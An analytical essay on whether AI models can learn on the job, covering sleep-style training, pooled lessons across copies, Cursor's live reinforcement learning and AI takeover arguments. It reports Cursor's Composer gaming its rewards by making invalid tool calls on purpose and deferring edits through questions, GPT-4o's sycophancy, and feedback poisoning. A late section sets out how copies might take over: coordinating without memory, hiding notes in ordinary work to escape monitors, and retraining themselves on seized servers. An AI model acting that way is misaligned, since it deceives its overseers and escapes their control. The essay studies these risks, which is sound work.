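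In another test, the models learned to translate two languages that were new to them, Manchu and Kalamang. The ordinary model's performance dropped steeply when it learned one after the other, while the version of Hope with three additional levels did nearly as well as the ordinary model had when it learned each language alone. The design doesn't seem to sacrifice general ability, at least in small models. A version of Hope with 1.3 billion weights, trained from scratch, averaged 58.0 on standard language and reasoning tests, compared with 53.4 for a standard model.

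In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) gave a model periods when it takes in no new material and reorganises what it has learned. In the first stage of each period, before a fast block changes, the system adds a small set of new weights to a slower block. As in LoRA, it trains only the new weights, using distillation so that the model will still behave as it did before the change. These additions also increase the model's capacity over time. In the second stage, "dreaming", the model writes its own practice material and is rewarded for material that improves its performance.

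One experiment tested how well a model could answer questions about passages it had studied but could no longer see:

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No study | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL (an earlier method in which a model writes its own training material) | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Full sleep method | 48.9% | 46.2% |

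Most of the improvement came from dreaming, which accounted for 10.0 of the 14.3 points gained with 200 passages. This fits the finding that varied examples teach a fact better than repetition. The full method beat SEAL by only about two to three points, and the model still got more than half the questions wrong, although the answers were in the passages. A worker who remembered so little of a policy manual after studying it this thoroughly would still have to look things up, as agents with memory stores already do.

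### What was available by December 2026

These experiments don't settle how well the methods would work on the best models, because the largest language model they updated had 8 billion weights. Qwen3-235B has about 30 times as many, and it is not among the most capable models of late 2026. Larger models learn more from their context, which should make them better teachers in distillation, but Fallah and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found worse forgetting in larger models.

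Products for individual users still mostly learn through stored text, and none of the leading developers appears to offer an assistant whose weights change continuously with one person's use. Customers can pay for fine-tuning, but they have to collect the examples and decide when to train. People with suitable hardware and technical skills can train open-weight models themselves. Fallah and colleagues mention software that trains a model on its user's conversations with the agent platform OpenClaw, but there is little evidence about how an assistant trained this way performs after six months.

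Google presented its sleep method to a wider audience on October 27, 2026. In *The sleep framework*, Google Research acknowledges that LLMs "remain largely static" once deployed. The announcement describes research, not a product that anyone can use as a worker.

Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two. Ten months later, researchers have made progress on most parts of the problem separately. CLaaS learned from 100 attempts, Dong and colleagues turned written lessons into better play with little visible forgetting, and Hope learned two new languages without mixing them up. But no published system combines these abilities in a frontier model and keeps them through months of changing facts and unreliable feedback.

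Amodei's period runs until early 2028, so his guess could easily be right. Developers may have better methods that they haven't published, and AI is speeding up their research. They may also choose not to release what they have, and Amodei has suggested that withholding continual learning might be one way to keep AI systems safe. A limited version, in which a small set of added weights learns a firm's written lessons overnight, seems achievable by 2028 with methods like these. An agent that learns from a single correction as reliably as a good employee would need a much larger advance, unless it keeps most of what it learns in notes instead of its weights.

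## Would copies that share what they learn overturn the limit?

Patel's June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast also gives a reason to think AI could eventually learn jobs much faster than people do. He wrote that once a model can learn at work, its copies will be able to combine their lessons, so that one AI is in effect learning every job in the world. He thought such an AI might soon amount to a superintelligence, even without further improvements to its algorithms. People share lessons much less easily. When a bank employee works out what the compliance team wants, her colleagues benefit only if she tells them or writes it down.

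Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had already given a technical reason to expect this. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), he argued that knowledge in a brain depends on that particular brain, so a student can get it only by imitating the teacher, which is slow. Digital copies of a model are identical, so thousands of them can study different data and then average the changes to their weights. In an interview excerpt, *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* (CEOInterviews), he says copies with a trillion connections would exchange about a trillion bits this way.

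The trillion bits are the size of the message, which may be far more than the copies have learned. If each of 10,000 copies finds out only whether one case succeeded, those results contain at most 10,000 bits in total, however many weights the copies adjust. Hinton's examples, GPT-4 and Gemini, also pooled their learning during training, when the developer controlled all the data. Pooling is harder when the copies work for different customers. The evidence so far suggests that pooling can spread lessons that apply widely, but it can't supply lessons that only one firm or client could teach.

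### Three ways to pool

The simplest method is a shared memory store. Spark, a system built by Tablan and colleagues, runs on its own server. Any connected agent can search the rules that other agents have written, even agents built on a different model. Spark also looks for groups of related rules and derives more general ones that no agent had proposed.

A developer can instead collect records from all the copies and train one central model on them. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a version suggested by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Agents do jobs and bring their lessons back to a "hive mind" model, which learns from all of them in batches. Each agent could be a specialist, with the same core reasoning ability plus the knowledge its job requires. The customer-support assistant that learned from thousands of human chats was an early, limited case of central training,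 with people supplying the experience.

Hinton's method merges changes to the weights directly. If n copies start from the same weights, θ, and copy i wants to change them by Δᵢ, the merged weights are

θ′ = θ + (1/n)·Σᵢ Δᵢ

When each copy takes one small training step on an equal amount of data, averaging the steps has the same effect as one step on all the data. Developers already use this to train a model on many machines. The equivalence breaks down if the copies train separately for weeks before merging, because each copy's later steps depend on its own earlier ones. Averaging also dilutes rare lessons. If one copy in 10,000 raises a weight by 1 and the others don't change it, the merged weight rises by only 0.0001.

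Google began testing a version of this in its phone keyboard in 2017, so that phones could send weight changes instead of the text people had typed. But a keyboard's word predictor is far simpler than an AI agent, and we have much less evidence about merging the weights of agents that do whole jobs. Most of the useful evidence on pooling what copies learn comes from shared notes and central retraining.

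### Can one model use another's notes?

In their banking experiment, Tablan and colleagues also tested whether lessons could pass from one model to another. Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 had each built up notes from verdicts and corrections, and the researchers gave each model the other's notes. Each model could search these notes but not change them.

| Model | No notes | Its own notes | The other model's notes |
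|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | 39.7% | 31.4% |

Both models did better with the other's notes than with none. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22.4 percentage points (95% interval 16.0 to 28.9) and Sonnet 5's by 6.6 points (1.8 to 11.9). Mistral Large also did better with Sonnet's notes than with its own. This is partly because its average with its own notes includes first attempts, when it had almost no notes, but even on its fourth attempt it solved only 24% of the tasks.

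Mistral Large seems to have gained much more because it had more to learn. Sonnet 5 had solved 49 tasks that Mistral Large never solved alone, while Mistral Large had solved only seven that Sonnet 5 never did. On those tasks, each model succeeded in about 31% of attempts after reading the other's notes, though Sonnet 5's figure comes from only 28 attempts.

This is good evidence that written lessons can help an agent that did not have the original experience. Like the main experiment, it doesn't show that such lessons help with new kinds of cases, and it did not involve thousands of agents writing to one store at once.

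Copies of a single model might find each other's notes easier to use than notes from a different model. MemCollab, a study cited by Tablan and colleagues, found that giving one model another's notes without adapting them can make it perform worse than it would with no notes, because the notes reflect the habits of the model that wrote them as well as the task. Identical copies have the same habits, but they also have the same blind spots, so they have less to teach each other unless they meet different cases.

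A larger store of lessons can also make an AI perform worse. In the code-repair experiment, using a single memory for all types of task gave slightly worse results than no learning. An AI that learns every job would need to be very good at recognising which job a lesson belongs to.

### Cursor's models learn from their users

The company behind the code editor Cursor has used live feedback to update its models' weights since 2025. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and was handling over 400 million requests a day when Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described the method that September. In a simplified version, the model gets a reward of 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if it suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

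0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best if it makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. The speed matters because the training method relies on feedback on the current version's behavior, and feedback on an older version can lead to bad updates.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The model may have learned mainly when not to make a suggestion, which is useful for an assistant but is a small part of a programmer's job.

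In March 2026, Cursor described a similar system for Composer, its coding agent. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues), each cycle collects billions of tokens from people's use of the current version and turns their reactions into rewards. The company then adjusts all the model's weights, tests the new version and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

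In a comparison run on live users, edits by Cursor's Composer stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied replies 3.13% less often, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These are Cursor's own figures, without error margins, but they show that using weight updates to pool what copies learn can work in a commercial product.

Learning this way also takes a lot of experience. Composer used billions of tokens per cycle for improvements of a few percent. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, an office worker would need around 190 working years to hear or read one billion. The comparison is rough, because an agent's tokens include whole files and program output that a person would skim. But Jackson and colleagues say that the feedback is noisy and that training needs large batches to make progress.

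Live feedback may not be the main source of Composer's progress either. When Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026, it attributed the improvement to more training, more complex simulated tasks and new learning methods. The new methods could include learning from users, but more training and harder simulated tasks are ordinary ways to improve a model before release. Every user of a Composer version also gets the same weights, so the system does not adapt a copy to one team's habits, although Jackson and colleagues wrote that they were exploring versions for particular organisations.

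### What 10,000 copies could learn in a day

Suppose 10,000 copies each do a day's work. At 250 working days a year, they gain 40 work-years of experience between them. Suppose also that errors are proportional to n^−0.3, where n is days of experience. The exponent is an assumption, though it is close to the 0.28 that the Chinchilla paper estimated for training data. If all the lessons are useful everywhere and the copies share them perfectly, errors fall to 10,000^−0.3, or about 6%, of what they would be for one copy with a day of experience.

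Most jobs also require local knowledge, which is useful mainly in one firm, team or client relationship. Let ℓ be the share of errors due to a lack of local knowledge. If pooling can't reduce that part, the remaining errors are

ℓ + (1 − ℓ)·n^−0.3

With ℓ at 70%, this is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.063, or about 72%. Forty work-years of experience would have removed little more than a quarter of the errors. The last column of this table shows how long a single worker would need to do as well without any pooling, if that worker kept both local and general lessons and improved at the same rate:

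| Share of errors due to local knowledge | Errors left after 10,000 copies pool one day | Days a single worker would need |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 10,000 |
| 30% | 34% | 35 |
| 50% | 53% | 8 |
| 70% | 72% | 3 |
| 90% | 91% | 1.4 |

The exact figures matter little, but other exponents would give a similar pattern. Pooling is very valuable when nearly all the knowledge is general, and its advantage shrinks quickly as the share of local knowledge rises. That share surely differs between jobs.

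Copies at the same firm can pool local lessons too. Suppose the 10,000 copies work for 100 firms, 100 at each. If each firm's copies share what they learn about the firm, and all 10,000 share the rest, the 70% case improves to 0.7 × 100^−0.3 + 0.3 × 10,000^−0.3, or about 19%. Most of that improvement comes from sharing within the firm. A large bank with hundreds of copies answering customers could gain a lot from pooling, while a podcaster with one AI editor would have to teach it his taste himself.

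Repetition would reduce the benefit of sharing less than one might expect. If nine days in ten taught the copies nothing new, they would still have the equivalent of 1,000 useful days, and errors from lack of general knowledge would fall to 13% instead of 6%.

### Ten thousand days at once are not one long project

The formula treats a day's work by 10,000 copies as equal to 10,000 consecutive days by one worker. That is reasonable for a job like answering simple customer questions, where each case is short and the result is soon clear. It's much less reasonable for small-business lending. The copies could assess 10,000 applications in a day, but nobody would know for months or years which borrowers would repay. Records of old loans would help, but a developer could have used those in ordinary training.

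Delayed feedback limits how many times the copies can try something, see the result and try something better. If a project takes a month to show results, there can be only 12 rounds in a year, whether the firm runs ten copies or a million. More copies allow more experiments in each round but do not make the rounds shorter. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which is one reason Cursor can update it several times a day. Jackson and colleagues expect that as agents take on longer tasks, feedback will become less frequent but also clearer, because users will be judging a finished piece of work.

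A long project also builds up its own history. An engineer six months in knows why the team rejected the obvious design in the second month. A copy would not learn that reason from what thousands of other copies learned on their first days on other projects.

A commenter on Patel's December essay argued that a large group of agents could still learn most jobs faster than people. The group could notice which skills it lacked, build practice tasks and send tens of thousands of copies to collect data. Even if it needed 1,000 times as much data as a person, it might get the data sooner. The commenter made an exception for winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. Few jobs are that extreme, but running a company through a merger has some of the same problem.

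### Confidential and conflicting lessons

Many customers will not let an AI company share what its copies learn from them. Spark can divide its store into isolated sections with their own access rules, and it tells agents to record general patterns instead of names or account numbers. Removing names isn't always enough, because a rule about which payments a bank checks for fraud identifies no customer but would still be useful to criminals and competitors.

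Central retraining makes confidentiality harder to protect, because LLMs sometimes reproduce passages from their training data and a developer cannot easily remove one client's contribution afterwards. Some customers won't let their data leave their own networks. According to *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL*, Cursor launched agents that run inside a customer's network the day before it announced Composer's live training. A firm that needs such an agent is unlikely to want its code in a shared training set. In the arithmetic above, a contract that forbids sharing has the same effect as local knowledge, because it confines the lesson to one firm.

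Lessons can also contradict each other. When a hotel charges a customer twice, one bank may want staff to ask the hotel to release the extra charge, while another wants them to open a dispute at once. A shared store can keep both rules if each specifies the bank. But averaging the copies' weights can erase both lessons. If one copy raises a weight by 1 to learn the first policy and another lowers it by 1 to learn the second, the average change is zero.

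Giving every firm its own weights would prevent this, but it would be expensive. The weights of a model the size of Qwen3-235B take up about 470 GB, so 10,000 separate sets would need 4,700 terabytes. The bigger problem is that Patel estimates personal weights could make the same work over a hundred times as expensive. Small low-rank additions to a shared model would cost far less, and they resemble Millidge's idea of a common core with specialised knowledge. A firm could also keep its local lessons in notes and use the weights only for general skills.

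### Feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

A mistake that one employee learns usually stays in one office, but if AI copies pool what they learn, a mistake could spread to all of them. Attackers would plant some of these mistakes on purpose. Someone with 50 fake accounts might supply a tiny fraction of all feedback but most of the feedback on a rare, important question. Filters can remove obvious attacks, but a plausible lie about an unusual case is hard to tell from a valuable correction.

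Honest feedback can mislead a model too. Cursor at first threw away examples in which Composer made an invalid request to one of its tools, so Composer learned to make invalid requests on purpose when it was likely to fail and be penalized. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Composer would have edited less and less if Jackson and colleagues hadn't noticed this through monitoring and changed the rewards. They argue that live training has an advantage here, because real users complain when a model cheats, while a simulation records a high score.

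That helps only if users can see the problem and their reactions reveal it. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes how the company originally designed its coding assistant, Copilot, to get as many suggestions accepted as possible. It then realised this could favour many short, simple suggestions, so it also began to measure how much of the suggested code stayed in the final program.

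OpenAI had a more serious case in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model sycophantic. The model flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked helpful by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes that users' ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

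Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. A few expert testers felt something was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, so the company went ahead. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up records that an answer pleased someone today, but not whether it may be bad for them over a month.

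OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Because this was an ordinary update rather than continuous learning, OpenAI had a known good version to return to. A model updated every five hours would have gone through about 19 new versions between that Friday and Tuesday. Its developer might have caught the problem sooner, but would also have had to work out which update caused it and which later lessons were worth keeping.

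Frequent updates therefore require tests that are fast and broad. Cursor runs its test suites before each release of Composer, and much of what matters in a coding agent is easy to test. But a five-hour cycle would leave little time for expert testers to check an assistant that people ask for personal advice, and expert testers were the only ones who noticed anything wrong with GPT-4o before its release.

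### Would the first company to solve this run away from the rest?

If copies could pool what they learn as well as Patel suggested in June 2025, the first company with a model that learns on the job might gain an unbeatable lead. More customers would bring more experience, which would improve the model and attract still more customers. By December he doubted that the lead would be unbeatable, partly because he expected gradual progress that rivals could copy. Earlier advantages that people expected to reinforce themselves, such as data from chatbot users, have done little to reduce competition.

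Patel also expects diminishing returns from more copies. The first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a great deal, but the millionth would probably see little that the other 999,999 had missed. Under the same invented formula, a company that pools the experience of 10,000 copies would make half as many errors from lack of general knowledge as a rival with 1,000 copies. If 70% of the starting errors come from lack of local knowledge, the first company's total errors would be 72% of the starting level and the rival's 74%, a difference few customers would notice. In a job that needs almost no local knowledge, the first company would make about half as many errors in total, which could be decisive. Rare cases also matter more in some jobs, such as AI research, where one unusual result may be worth more than thousands of routine ones.

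These arguments are about whether one company would pull ahead. They don't rule out rapid progress by every company, and a calculation by Greenblatt suggests how rapid it could be. In his comment under the June essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, he estimated that a human brain does perhaps 3×10²³ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) in a lifetime. He expected developers to soon use 10²⁷ FLOP to train one model, or about 3,300 human lifetimes' worth. If an AI could learn as much from each example as the best people do, using about as much computation as a brain, developers would already have enough computing power to make it vastly superhuman almost immediately.

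The argument depends on both conditions. Greenblatt noted that the change could be much slower if learning from few examples needs a lot of computation. If his lifetime figure covers 30 years, a year of human learning takes about 10²² FLOP, and 10,000 copies learning for a year at that rate would take 10²⁶, a tenth of the large training run. If each lesson required 100 times as much computation as it does in a brain, the same year would take as much computation as ten of those runs, and no one yet knows which figure is closer to the truth.

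Greenblatt thought AI would probably automate AI research before it matched the best human learners. It could make up for needing more examples by practising in simulations, using much more computing power and learning a skill once for all its copies. Cursor's experience is closer to this than to a model learning a job as quickly as a person does. Patel expected plenty of warning, because companies have a strong incentive to release early, flawed versions.

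### Reasons to keep the weights frozen

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) describes a paper in which models with up to 27 billion weights repaired damage deliberately done to them, though that is far from learning a job. Frozen weights have commercial advantages even for a company that knows how to update them. One set can serve every customer cheaply, a customer's tested procedures won't suddenly break because of what someone else taught the model, and no client's secrets can reach another through an update.

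Fixed weights also make safety testing easier. Amodei told the columnist Ross Douthat in February 2026 that agents built on one fixed set of weights are like the same person in many situations, so their alignment (how well their goals match what people intend) stays constant. He said continual learning would create new alignment problems. He was not convinced that AI needs it, and suggested that leaving it out, perhaps under an international treaty, might be one way to make AI systems safe. He doubted that such a treaty would work, but thought the idea was at least worth considering.

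Pooling what the copies learn into one set of weights would leave a developer with one model to check, rather than the 10,000 slightly different models it would have if 10,000 copies each updated their own weights. But the developer would have to check that model after every update, and a harmful habit that got through would reach all the copies.

A rule against continual learning would also need to define what counts as learning. A treaty that covered only weight updates would miss other ways that a model's behavior can change. Tablan and colleagues improved both of their models without changing any weights. A shared store can spread bad lessons as well as good ones, and OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made its sycophancy worse.

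## How should the limit change a count of AI copies as workers?

Even if a model's weights stay frozen, its owner can run a very large number of copies, and some people think the number alone could be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued this in his 2022 blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*.

Karnofsky thinks AI with human-level ability would be enough to take over the world, although many arguments about takeover involve a system far more intelligent than any person. He expects that hundreds of millions of copies could defeat humanity if each could do what a skilled person does at a computer and they worked together. His post does not discuss whether they would want to.

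### Where "several hundred million" comes from

Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. Karnofsky assumes that the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train and that each copy uses 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The computation that trained the model could therefore run copies for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

in total, or about 317 million years. That is roughly 300 million copies for a year each.

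Karnofsky adapted both figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computation AI will need partly by comparison with the human brain. The figures are based on such an AI arriving fairly early, around 2036, and he says the report's central assumptions would give even more copies. He calculates that several hundred million copies would be over 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. He regards this as a starting point, because the copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and find cheaper ways to run themselves.

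The count is much smaller for present training runs. The compute for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the size that Greenblatt expected developers to reach soon, could run about 317,000 copies for a year at the same 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each, which is closer to the staff of one very large company. However, current models may need less compute to run than Karnofsky assumed. A model performs roughly two operations per weight for each token, so one that uses 100 billion weights per token could produce 500 tokens a second with 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. A copy can also run for all 8,760 hours of a year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000.

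The developer also needs access to the hardware after training. A developer that rented the hardware and spent its whole budget on training would have to raise more money to run the copies.

Karnofsky assumes an AI that can do anything a person working remotely could do. People who work remotely learn on the job, so such an AI would too, and his count would need no correction. The correction matters when someone applies the same arithmetic to models like those of 2026. It can be a discount, which counts each copy as a fraction of an experienced worker, or an exclusion, which counts copies as zero workers in jobs they can't hold at all.

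### Counting each copy as part of a worker

To work out a discount, one has to compare a copy with an employee's average output over their whole stay, including the slow early months. With the learning curve used earlier for support agents, a worker who stays for T months has an average output of

P − (P − p0)·(τ/T)·(1 − exp(−T/τ))

Suppose a new employee starts at 0.5, approaches a plateau of 1 with τ = 4 months, and leaves after 24 months. The employee's average over that time is 1 − 0.5 × (4/24) × 0.998, or about 0.92. If a frozen copy works at a constant 0.6, slightly better than a newcomer because of its broad training, it counts as 0.6/0.92, or about 0.65 of a worker.

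These numbers are invented, so the table also tries some less favourable ones:

| Job | Human start, τ and length of stay | Human average | Frozen copy | One copy counts as | 300 million copies count as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 0.5, 4 months, 2 years | 0.92 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 196 million |
| High staff turnover | 0.5, 4 months, 8 months | 0.78 | 0.6 | 0.77 | 230 million |
| Slow to learn | 0.2, 2 years, 10 years | 0.84 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 71 million |
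| Very slow to learn | 0.05, 3 years, 20 years | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 17 million |

Even in the last row, where a newcomer is almost useless, the copies equal 17 million experienced workers. The 300 million copies would match the staff of one large technology company only if each were worth less than a thousandth of a worker. In the main example, the copies' longer hours alone would more than offset the discount.

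A discount has a larger effect on how fast the population could grow. Suppose running a copy costs half of what an experienced worker's output is worth. A copy that matches the worker leaves 50% of that value to spend on more hardware, while a copy that produces 65% as much leaves 15%. The 35% discount therefore removes 70% of the money for growth. If computing prices rise as AI becomes more useful, the margin could disappear.

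Removing the limit could also reduce the total work that AI copies do. If Patel's estimate of the cost of personal weights is right, the hardware for 300 million frozen copies would run fewer than 3 million copies that each learned in their own weights. The frozen copies would do far more work in total, even if each counted as only 0.65 of a worker. However, there are cheaper ways for copies to learn, such as keeping notes, so the choice isn't only between these two.

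### Jobs that frozen copies can't do

The discount assumes that output adds up, so that two copies at 0.5 are as good as one experienced worker. That is plausible for answering customers' questions but wrong for Patel's video editor, because ten mediocre cuts of an interview don't combine into a good one. If a job requires a standard that no newcomer reaches, and copies stay newcomers, adding more copies doesn't help.

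A small amount of such work can hold up a large project. Suppose 5% of the work in a weapons programme has to come from people with years of experience in a particular plant, and the copies have persuaded 1,000 of them to help. The project can't advance faster than those 1,000 people do their share, so it can use the equivalent of at most 20,000 workers (1,000/0.05). About 29,000 copies, each worth 0.65 of a worker, could do the work of the other 19,000, and the remaining 299.97 million copies would have nothing to do on that project.

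If AI copies can't do certain jobs at all, that can undermine the argument from numbers even when counting each copy as less than one worker barely affects it. But the copies would need only one route to power, and they could choose one that avoids those jobs. Their inability to do them protects people only if every workable route includes such a job and the AI can't recruit, trick or threaten enough people into doing it.

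Copies can't always divide up a long project, because its later steps depend on what happened earlier. For this reason, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task.

### What would a takeover require?

Karnofsky describes copies hacking computer systems, developing weapons, making money, recruiting human allies and running factories from a secure "AI headquarters". Some of these activities depend more than others on months of experience in one place.

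Hacking seems to depend least on learning on the job. On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which tested whether models could break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Experts had spent five months building the network, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

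An employee might need months to learn a company's network, but these agents learned enough to break into this one within a session. The test was easier than a real attack because the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave the model a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The safeguards would matter less in a takeover by an AI that had found a way around them. The missing defenders matter more, because an intruder who wants to stay unnoticed for months needs local knowledge of what normal activity looks like at that company.

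Research varies more in how much it depends on learning on the job. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. Mowshowitz's post *New Math from OpenAI* says the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, which puts its success rate at about 9%. The failures did little harm because OpenAI could ignore them. A mathematician usually spends years on a field before solving an open problem in it, but this model had learned what it needed in training. Work like this suits a large number of copies that never learn on the job.

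Models can also do increasingly long technical tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that these horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. As with METR's earlier time horizons, the hours measure how long a skilled outsider would take to do the same tasks.

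The same METR update reported much weaker results on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Practice might improve this kind of judgement, but so might more general training. A weapons project would involve both kinds of work and also need physical experiments, which a copy can't speed up by thinking faster.

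How much an AI needs on-the-job learning to persuade people depends on how long the relationship lasts. A copy that sends one fraudulent message to each of a million strangers needs no local experience, and it can treat the failures much as OpenAI treated the unsolved problems. Keeping one official loyal for a year is harder, because the AI has to remember what it promised and notice when the person is losing confidence. Notes should help a good deal, since most of the history is in messages that a later session can read, but a sense of when to stop pushing would be harder to pass on.

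Running organisations is probably the work that depends most on experience. The closest evidence comes from ordinary office work, such as the Epoch AI tasks that Hong reported on, though the models failed those mostly because of weak judgement. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data OpenAI and Google have published about AI use in their own companies. At an 80% success rate, extending METR's chart gives task lengths 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured and 41 times as long as Google's. Missing local knowledge would produce a gap like this, but so would vague instructions or stricter judges.

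However, copies might need less of this experience in an organisation they built for themselves. Much of the local knowledge in a bank exists because people there have habits that nobody wrote down. Copies could record every decision in text from the first day and give the full record to each new copy. They would still have to learn how their factories behave, and the tenfold gains from experience in assembling airframes suggest this can take a lot of practice.

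### Long projects that have to stay secret

The lack of on-the-job learning looks more serious for a takeover, which might take years of preparation. If a model with a 27-hour horizon attempts a six-month project (about 1,000 working hours), METR's formula with β at 1 gives odds of success of 27 to 1,000, or a 2.6% chance. If 100 copies tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 93%.

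This extends the formula far beyond the tasks METR used, and the copies would not fail independently. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If the copies fail because of something they all lack, the hundredth will fail too. The need for secrecy lowers their chances further because, unlike a wrong proof that a mathematician can ignore, a failed attempt to build a weapon or bribe an official can expose the other copies and may end the conspiracy.

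Frozen copies also need files, messages or some other record to carry a plan from one session to the next, whereas a human conspirator can remember a plan for years. If that record is on the developer's servers, people or monitoring software may find it. Karnofsky suggests that copies could coordinate by opening email accounts and writing to each other, but that leaves a record too.

The copies could get around this problem. Their identical weights give them similar tendencies, so each might recognise an opportunity without remembering an agreement to wait for one. In Karnofsky's main scenario, the AIs mostly behave well until they see a chance to act together. This requires much less memory than building a weapon. They might also hide notes inside ordinary work.

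Developers keep the weights frozen partly by choice. Copies that gained control of their own servers could train themselves on what they had learned, using methods researchers have already tried on small models. They would face the same technical problems, including catastrophic forgetting, but would have no safety team to stop them. The limit is therefore likely to slow a takeover most in its early stages, before the AI has its own hardware.

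Experience would matter most in Karnofsky's alternative scenario, where people run very few human-level AIs. In that scenario, one AI breaks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, then recruits people and earns money without attracting attention. A handful of copies can't survive many failures, so they would depend more on learning from each failure.

### Could the copies remove the limit themselves?

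AI research is the activity where numbers could matter most, because frozen copies might discover how to make later models learn. The main evidence that AI is already speeding up such research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This is the report that contributed to Patel's change of view, and its estimate that progress had doubled has a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the AI that does the next round of research.)

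Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. But other evidence points the same way. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) discusses OpenAI's figures for how well its models predict text from the company's own code. Since early 2026, the models' error has fallen about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025, though a speedup on one measure doesn't show that AI caused it.

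A small experiment shows how better models can speed up research without learning on the job. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR asked researchers to make a fine-tuning program run faster and randomly assigned each to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. The experiment was a pilot on one task, and people still directed the work.

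METR did not think that AI could yet do such research alone. In June, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5 probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks. On an open-ended task, the model had chosen poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR (2026) also wrote that full automation of AI research was unlikely with the later Mythos 5.2. It was uncertain about this, and it relied on observations from September, before it had finished its larger investigation of Anthropic.

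In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, says he thinks METR's report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. A doubling of speed without enough extra hardware to explain it rules out the most pessimistic views about computing power as a bottleneck. But computing power could still become a bottleneck later, when many more AI researchers are competing to run experiments on the same chips.

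The first conclusion may be enough in the case of on-the-job learning. If research on this problem also doubled in speed, the five to ten years Patel once expected it to take would become two and a half to five, even with no further acceleration.

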